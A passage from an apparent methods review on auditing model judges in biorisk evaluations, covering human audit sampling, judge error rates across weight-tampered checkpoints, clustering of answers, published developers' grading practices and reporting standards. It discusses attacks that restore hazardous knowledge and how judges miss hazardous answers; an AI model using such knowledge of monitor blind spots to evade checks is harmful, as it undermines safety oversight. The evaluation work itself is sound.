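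Ao and colleagues therefore give every answer a known minimum chance of an audit and weight the audited answers accordingly, as in sampling within one checkpoint. This randomization keeps the estimate right on average, however biased the judge is. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* tested this by making all the simulated judges wrong on the same items, about 8% of the total. The intervals stayed valid, because a poor judge only increases the number of human labels needed.

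### How long must human sampling continue?

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, studied how far a good judge can replace human readings in a ranking. Their method, PP-Rank, is for sites where people compare two models' answers and the site uses earlier votes to pick the next pair. It combines the votes with a judge's predictions, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was shown, and gives the judge's predictions more weight when they match people's votes better.

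One study tested ways to identify the best of ten models, using their real answers and preferences simulated by a model trained to score answers. Each trial had 10,000 comparisons and succeeded if simultaneous confidence intervals placed the best model above all nine others. Uniform sampling with simulated human votes alone succeeded in 38% of trials. Aiming most comparisons at models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding a model judge's predictions raised it to 74%.

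The weights were essential for reliable intervals. Under one targeted sampling policy, a standard tuned estimator without them gave nominal 90% intervals that almost never contained the true difference for the worst-covered pair of models. With the weights, coverage for the worst-covered pair was 88%.

Sargent and colleagues also proved that if people's preferences are noisy and the chance of showing them some pair shrinks toward zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual speed, where four times as many comparisons halve the error. This holds however good the judge is, unless it predicts every individual vote. A better judge does allow a lower minimum rate of human sampling. In a separate simulation, evaluation costs fell by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a middling one and almost nothing with a useless one.

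The invented developer should keep the random share in every round, even after the judge has done well on the first few checkpoints. Even with 10,000 comparisons and a helpful judge, the trials failed to certify the best of ten models about a quarter of the time. With only 400 readings, the developer can hope to find a checkpoint that stands far above the others but cannot certify a close ranking.

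### Do a judge's error rates carry over between checkpoints?

The developer could save many expert readings by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and using them to correct the flag rate of every checkpoint. That works only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them, which is doubtful because tampering can change how often a model refuses, how long its answers are and whether they are coherent. A safeguard can change these too. O'Brien and colleagues excluded Tamirisa and colleagues' training method from their comparison partly because earlier tests had found that it made models much less fluent.

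Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived the error that results. Suppose that the developer measured sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* on one set of answers, and that the true values on a new checkpoint are *Se*′ and *Sp*′. If *h* is the checkpoint's hazardous-answer rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction is off by

[*h*(*Se*′ − *Se*) + (1 − *h*)(*Sp* − *Sp*′)] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

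For example, suppose the judge usually catches 80% of hazardous answers and has a specificity of 95%, and these figures are used to correct the rates of two checkpoints. The first has a true rate of 20%, but the judge catches only 50% of its hazardous answers and has a specificity of 98%. Its corrected rate would be 8.8%. The second has a true rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90% of its hazardous answers with the usual specificity. Its corrected rate would be 11.3%, so the safer checkpoint would look worse.

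A majority vote over repeated runs of the judge can make this worse. If each run independently catches 30% of one kind of hazardous answer, a majority of three runs catches only about 22%, because voting moves accuracy further from one half.

Ameur and colleagues simulated a judge whose error rates differed across four AI agents. Correcting the judge's scores with one shared pair of error rates gave estimates up to 24.5 points off and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 trials. Estimates based on a random human audit of each agent's own work had a bias below 0.3 points. There is less evidence from real judges. In an earlier analysis of public data on web-browsing agents, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest records but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The longer records may have differed in other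 ways, so length may not explain the drop.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting real grades for judge error can reverse the ranking of two models if the correction uses the same error rates for both. On biology exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two judges were far better at grading Qwen, with a Youden's J of 0.38 and 0.53, compared with 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma. With shared error rates, the correction put Gemma behind by 33 points under one judge and 22 under the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Separate error rates for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide. The tuned estimator, calibrated separately on each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points.

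Part of the explanation may be that judges make some of the same mistakes as the models they grade. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A checkpoint damaged by an attack is a weaker model, so judges may well overstate its accuracy too.

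The closest evidence on attacks comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which had people label 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under five attacks. Judges' accuracy varied by attack, by model and by the combination of the two. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, one judge was right 45% of the time about one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of the time about another's. In one comparison, the attack the judge rated most successful came last once the researchers counted only the share of flags that people confirmed. That attack made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the judge many chances to raise a false flag.

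Those results probably overstate the problem for a hazard audit. People labeled only answers that another judge had flagged, which removed the easy refusals. They also marked an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even when its content was wrong. The paper tested no attacks that alter weights and leaves them to future work. Chen and colleagues leave open how their estimators behave when answer style changes between the calibration set and the test. None of these studies measured how a judge's errors change from one tampered checkpoint to the next, so a developer has to check this on its own checkpoints.

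### Pooled, separate and partly pooled error rates

The developer can pool the experts' grades from all checkpoints to measure the judge's errors, measure them separately for each checkpoint, or combine the two. Pooling gives the smallest random error, but it misestimates the judge's errors on any checkpoint where the judge behaves unusually. Separate estimates avoid this problem, but the 20 or so hazardous answers in a random audit come to about one per checkpoint, which is too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

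Partial pooling starts from the pooled rate and moves toward the checkpoint's own rate as far as the data justify. The weight on the checkpoint's own rate is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *v*)

where *τ* is the typical real spread of the error rate between checkpoints and *v* is the squared standard error of the checkpoint's own rate. Suppose the pooled false-flag rate is 5%, and that on one checkpoint the judge wrongly flagged six of 40 harmless answers, or 15%. The judge flags 20% of all this checkpoint's answers, and its sensitivity is 80%. The corrected hazardous-answer rate then depends heavily on the method:

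| Method | False-flag rate used | Corrected hazardous-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Partly pooled, real spread of 1 point | 5.8% | 19.2% |
| Partly pooled, real spread of 3 points | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| Partly pooled, real spread of 10 points | 13.9% | 9.2% |
| This checkpoint only | 15.0% | 7.7% |

The spread is therefore decisive, but the developer has little information about it. With about 19 harmless answers per checkpoint, chance alone would make the observed false-flag rates differ by about five points, which could hide a real spread of three. If experts have read nothing from a checkpoint, its partly pooled error rate is just the average of the others. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly argues that when a statistical model is used to estimate a judge's bias, the data cannot determine the bias of interest, so the correction reflects the modeler's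 assumptions. Shen and colleagues place limits on a judge's error rates, which is another compromise between pooled and separate rates, but they did not test it across checkpoints.

Partial pooling of the hazardous-answer rates themselves pulls the highest rate toward the average, which removes much of the selection inflation but also lowers the estimate for a checkpoint that really is dangerous. If experts found eight hazardous answers in 40 on one checkpoint, and the developer assumed an average rate of 5% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the estimate would fall from 20% to 11.5%. For a safety test, fresh expert readings are a better way to correct the inflation.

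Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing error rates, and reporting the difference in J with its interval. The interval must include zero for sharing to be safe, but this does not prove that sharing is safe. In his mathematics questions the interval included zero, yet the shared correction produced a clear difference between two models whose true accuracy was almost equal.

The invented developer cannot measure J for 20 checkpoints but could compare two or three groups, such as checkpoints that still write fluently and checkpoints that the attack has damaged. With finer groups, each group would soon have too few expert grades. When Ameur and colleagues split simulated records into 48 types and required five human labels for each outcome, 600 labels covered only 21% of the target records, and 4,800 covered 80%. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points, compared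 with about two points for a random audit of 12% of the target records. The developer should therefore use pooled error rates only to decide which checkpoints lead, and then rely on experts' readings of those checkpoints' own answers.

### Ten answers to one question

The standard errors above are calculated as if every answer were independent, but the 500 answers from each checkpoint come from 50 questions, asked ten times each. If an attack has restored the knowledge behind one question and not another, the model will tend to answer the first correctly every time and the second never. Ten answers to one question then provide less information than one answer to each of ten questions.

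The formula for effective votes among similar judges also applies to answers to the same question. With 50 questions, ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 500 answers count as 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 91 independent answers. Asking each question a thousand times would add little, because 50 questions cannot count as more than 50 / 0.5 = 100 independent answers, and only new questions can raise that limit.

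Treating related tasks as independent produces false findings. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 code repositories. Statistical tests that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, when the rate should have been at most 5%. Tests that treated each repository as one unit did so in 3.5%.

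Clustering matters less if the developer cares only about these 50 questions. At a true rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, reading one answer to each question gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points for the rate on those 50. The standard error for the rate on similar questions in general is 3.1 points. The second figure is usually the relevant one because misusers will ask their own questions.

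### Choosing which questions and answers to read

Experts should read one answer to each of many questions before reading a second answer to any. Twenty readings count as 20 independent readings if they cover 20 questions, but as fewer than four if they cover only two. The two-stage design's 160 final readings are about three per question, so they count as about 76, which raises the standard error from about three points to 4.6. The developer would do better to hold back some questions from the screening for the final stage, if the experts can write enough questions.

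Experts should read answers to the same questions from each of the leading checkpoints. Some questions are easier than others for every checkpoint, and using the same ones removes that difference from the comparison. For example, experts might read 50 answers from each of two checkpoints that both have a rate of 5%, with one answer per question. If the checkpoints get different questions, the standard error of the difference between their rates is 4.4 points. If they get the same questions and their grades have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 3.1 points, as if the experts had read twice as many answers. A developer who calculates the interval by resampling has to resample whole questions, each with all its answers.

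Giving several checkpoints the same questions may also save experts reading time. Ao and colleagues showed that it is more efficient to audit several systems on the same case when one expert reference can score all their outputs, even if the judge is uninformative. Likewise, an expert who has worked out what a correct answer to a hazardous question must contain can grade several checkpoints' answers without starting again. The saving is smaller for open-ended questions with several valid routes. Shuffling still matters, because a weak answer may look better beside a worse one.

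For the random share, the questions should instead rotate from checkpoint to checkpoint so that the readings cover all 50. If experts read answers to the same five questions from all 16 checkpoints outside the top four, the 80 readings would miss any knowledge that the attacks restored only on the other 45. The developer should also keep questions that drew no hazardous answers from the first few checkpoints, because another attack may restore different knowledge. Testing only the questions that did draw hazardous answers would overstate the rate on the rest.

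## What have published evaluations done, and what should a report disclose?

Published evaluations of hazardous capability have mostly used either models or experts as graders. In the cases below, some developers used a model judge to grade scientific content, but none reports having experts check a sample of its grades. The only check with a full agreement figure concerns a simpler question, whether a model refused.

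Many developers avoid the problem by asking closed questions that software can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that such tests make up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) uses closed questions to test whether AI agents notice a hidden hazard in a research task. The agent picks its answer from a fixed list, and a program compares it with the answer that human reviewers assigned beforehand. Grading then takes almost no effort, but a fixed list cannot capture what a misuser would get from an open-ended answer.

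### Model graders with no reported audit

In OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues came close to judge-only grading. They used GPT-4o to grade short answers about mistakes in laboratory protocols, and an unnamed model to grade long-form answers against rubrics. Experts wrote questions and set the human baselines, but they report no expert check of either grader, no human review of a sample of grades, and no agreement figure. The study's 95% confidence intervals come from resampling, which cannot reveal consistent grading errors.

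This gap weakens the comparison with experts more than the comparison with other open-weight models. After further training, the model outscored the experts on the long-form questions, but the paper does not report whether the same grader marked the experts' answers. If a different grader did, or if the grader scored fluent writing higher, part of the model's lead may come from the grading. Among the open-weight models, a grader that scored every model too high by the same amount would not change the order. GPT-4o may have scored gpt-oss too high as a model from its own family, but that would be a cautious error in a release test because it would make gpt-oss look more dangerous than its rivals.

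Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate grader. One test of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, used World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Three open-weight models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) compared each answer with an expert-written rubric and a reference explanation, and decided by majority vote whether it was correct. Beam scored 37.9%. According to SecureBio, a score of 14% exceeds the average for biologists with doctorates.

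Reflection AI reports no expert check of the jury's verdicts on this test and no figure for how often the jurors agreed. All three jurors were among the 13 models under test, so each graded its own answers. The majority rule limits the effect of a juror's bias toward its own answers. Three other models scored within half a point of Beam, so a small grading error could change their order. Such an error would probably not change Reflection AI's conclusion that Beam's biological knowledge is similar to that of existing open-weight models, which scored up to 47.9%.

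Reflection AI ran this test on Beam with its safeguards in place, and Beam refused 4.9% of the questions. An attacked checkpoint might write quite different answers, so even a good audit of these grades would not show how well the jury grades an attacked model's answers.

### Judges that grade only refusals

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these evaluations, gives its judges a simpler task. The team put 542 prompts to 52 models ten times each, which produced about 282,000 answers. 398 of the prompts ask for information that a model should withhold from the general public, and the other 144 are harmless. If the developer's own filter blocked an answer, the team counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models voted on whether the answer contained the substance of what the prompt requested.

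The jury did not grade scientific accuracy, so an answer full of errors counts the same as an accurate one. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper limit on the information a user could get. This limit is especially loose for attacked checkpoints, which may answer everything and get much of it wrong. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists grading answer quality among the next steps.

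The three jurors agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. Marshall and colleagues write that comparisons between human and model grades gave similar results, but they do not say how many answers people graded, how the team chose those answers or who graded them. Agreement among the jurors is weak evidence of accuracy because judges often make the same mistakes.

Two results for gpt-oss-120b show why these details matter. Marshall and colleagues found that it refused 47.1% of the 398 dangerous prompts, while Reflection AI got 61.3% on the March 2026 version of the same benchmark. Reflection AI used its own jury, which included gpt-oss-120b, and ran each prompt three times instead of ten. It also counted empty answers as refusals, whereas Marshall and colleagues first checked whether the model's reasoning contained an answer. Any of these differences could explain part of the 14-point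 gap. If people had graded a random sample of answers from each test, readers could tell how much of the gap came from the juries.

Reflection AI checked the judge it used for its own refusal tests, which cover 15 kinds of harm. Three people independently labeled each of 600 answers. The judge matched the majority label 91.5% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8. The labelers' agreement with one another was 0.6 with six labels and 0.8 after the team merged two labels that the scoring treats alike.

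This is the most complete validation of any judge in these evaluations. But Reflection AI does not say how it chose the 600 answers, who the annotators were, or whether the judge's errors were mostly missed refusals or mostly false refusals. It reports as its main result that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. Without the rates of both kinds of error, a reader cannot correct that figure or tell whether it is too high or too low.

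### Expert-only grading

At the other end of the range, experts grade all the answers themselves. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, tested one unnamed open model on 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats. After the team removed refusals and nonsensical answers, 15 experts graded the remaining 942. The team argues that long-form answers rule out automated grading, though OpenAI and Reflection AI evidently disagree.

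Each expert scored 200 to 400 answers, assigned in random batches, for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept them. That works out to three to six readings of each answer. At ten minutes a reading, the pilot would have taken 500 to 1,000 hours, although the paper does not report the actual time. Repeating it for 20 attacked checkpoints would take at least 10,000 hours.

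The team took the median score for each answer, discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and recalculated the median. This changed the medians by less than 2%, but it removed the strongest disagreements. The paper gives no agreement statistic, so readers cannot tell whether the experts mostly agreed or differed widely.

The threshold and rule had a much larger effect. About 10% of the answers scored at least 6 out of 10 on all three of danger, accuracy and completeness, and 1% scored at least 8. When the team counted answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, the share at the lower threshold was 47.6%. But the paper's breakdown by topic puts that last figure above 75% for every topic, so the two results cannot come from the same calculation. Publishing the exact rule and the counts would let readers find the error.

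Three experts in the pilot tried a new grading tool that sometimes skipped answers, and all of them eventually switched to the older one. If a tool skips answers unnoticed during an audit, the sample may no longer be random. A developer should therefore report how many of the selected answers the experts graded, and why the rest were not graded.

Reflection AI also used an expert in a small trial. Twenty people without science training had five hours to write a laboratory plan, ten with help from Beam and ten with help from a rival model, Kimi K3. One expert graded each plan against 14 weighted criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 plans scored zero and one plan in the Kimi K3 group scored 56. If a second expert had scored that plan zero, the Kimi K3 average would have been 1.0. Reflection AI says the results are not statistically significant.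 It does not say whether the expert knew which model had helped with each plan.

The table places the evaluations on the range from judge only to expert only.

| Evaluation | Who graded | What they graded | Reported check on the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, open-ended biology | A model | Scientific content | None |
| Beam, World-Class Biology | Three models | Scientific content | None |
| BioTIER | Three models | Refusals | A comparison with people, without details |
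| Beam, refusal tests | A model | Refusals | 600 answers, each labeled by three people |
| Beam, participant trial | One expert | Scientific content | None |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark pilot | 15 experts | Scientific content and danger | Several readings per answer, no agreement figure |

### Why developers leave out audits

The most obvious reason is cost, since experts with the right knowledge and permission are scarce. Developers also write model reports to tight commercial schedules, and several teams may run different tests. A developer that uses an outside benchmark may assume that its creators have already checked the grading. RAND's comparison of judges with biologists is one such check, but it used different answers from the developer's and mostly older judges.

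Some developers may have checked their judges without publishing the results, so a missing figure does not prove that no check was done. The need for secrecy justifies withholding rubrics and sample answers, but not the number of answers that experts read or how often they disagreed with the judge, because those numbers reveal nothing hazardous.

Developers also have no settled practice to follow. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has launched an international working group on biological evaluations with Concordia AI, which may help develop an agreed method.

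### What the STREAM standard requires

The most detailed reporting rules come from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports. It has 28 criteria, each worth no points, half a point or one point. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer cannot rely on a validation study in the benchmark's original paper. The rules for grading open-ended answers are:

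| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and any affiliation | Also the number of graders and how the developer recruited them |
| Human grading process | Instructions or rubric in brief, and whether grading was blind | Also the number of graders per answer and how they settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as kappa or alpha, or a reason why none is suitable and a description of the disagreements |
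| Model grader | The model used | Also whether the developer modified it, and how |
| Model grading process | Instructions or rubric in brief, and how the model judged answers | Also a sample prompt, the number of grading runs and how the developer combined them |
| Validation of the model grader | Whether the developer compared it with experts, another model or nothing, with the experts' number and qualifications | An agreement statistic, and whether the comparison covered all the answers or a subset; or a brief reason for not validating |

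Under the last rule, the gpt-oss study and Beam's World-Class Biology test would earn nothing for validation, because neither report says whether any took place. A report earns half a point if it says only that the developer did not validate the judge, and the full point if it adds that expert time was too expensive. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately score the reporting rather than the quality of the test, and they write that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can still meet the standard.

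*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so developers could probably provide most of the requested information.

For validation, McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which three microbiologists grade a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. This example would earn full credit, but it would not show how many hazardous answers the judge missed. If 5% of the answers were hazardous, the 192 would include about ten of them. If the judge caught eight of the ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A judge's scores can also be inflated despite a high rank correlation, as they were in the FUSE study.

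The standard also does not require the developer to say how it chose the subset. A developer could get as much credit for validating a judge on plain refusals, which are easy to grade, as for validating it on a random sample.

### What a triage design adds

A scheme that combines a model judge with expert readings should meet the criteria for both human and model grading. Its report also has to explain how the developer chose which answers the experts would grade and combined the two sets of grades into one estimate.

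A report should first give the sampling rule and state that the developer fixed it before any expert read an answer. For each stratum, it should give the total number of answers and the number experts read, so that readers can calculate the chance of selection. It should also state how many audits the developer ran and whether anyone changed the judge's prompt after seeing the results.

A report should have a separate line for how many unflagged answers experts read and how many misses they found. Without the first number, readers cannot tell how much weight to give a finding of no misses.

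The report should say whether experts could see the judge's grade and explanation, the answer's stratum, or the source model. It should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, with an interval for each, and say whether the developer measured them on this test's answers or took them from an earlier test. It should also name the estimator and the interval method, and say which answers the estimate covers.

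Few of these details are sensitive. If a rubric or prompt is sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report. A report that does this loses no credit for omitting the details.

### A model disclosure

The invented developer could report a stratified audit of its 10,000 answers like this:

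> The developer asked 20 attacked checkpoints 50 open-ended questions, ten times each. A model judge graded all 10,000 answers once, using a rubric that two experts wrote, and flagged 875 (8.75%). The developer fixed the judge's prompt and the sampling rule before the audit and ran the audit once. Four biologists with doctorates read a random 126 of the flagged answers (14.4%) and a random 274 of the 9,125 unflagged ones (3.0%). They graded every answer selected, and found 58 of the flagged answers and three of the unflagged ones hazardous. They saw the answers in random order, without the judge's grades, the strata or the names of the checkpoints. Only one expert read each answer, so the developer has no measure of agreement between experts. After weighting each stratum by its size, the developer estimates that 5.0% of the 10,000 answers are hazardous (95% interval: 3.9% to 7.1%). The judge's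 estimated sensitivity is 80% (roughly 58% to 95%) and its specificity is 95% (94% to 96%). The 5.0% estimate is an average over the 20 checkpoints and does not show the rate for the worst checkpoint, for other questions or for other attacks. An outside institute holds the rubric and the judge's prompt, and confirms that they match this description.

The interval for the hazardous-answer rate combines exact limits for the two strata. It extends further above the estimate than below it because the experts found only three misses. The usual standard-error formula would give a narrower interval of 3.7% to 6.4%. Readers can use the counts to recalculate the interval by another method.

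Readers can also use the counts to apply a different limit. If a regulator would accept a rate of up to 8%, this audit supports release, judged by the average alone. If the limit were 6%, the audit would be inconclusive, and the developer would need more expert readings, mostly of unflagged answers.

The developer could close two gaps acknowledged in the disclosure. A second expert could read 40 of the 400 answers in about seven hours, which would give a rough measure of agreement between experts. If the developer used a two-stage design to find the worst checkpoint, it should report that checkpoint's result separately, along with the number of fresh answers read, the number of different questions they covered and the number of checkpoints screened.
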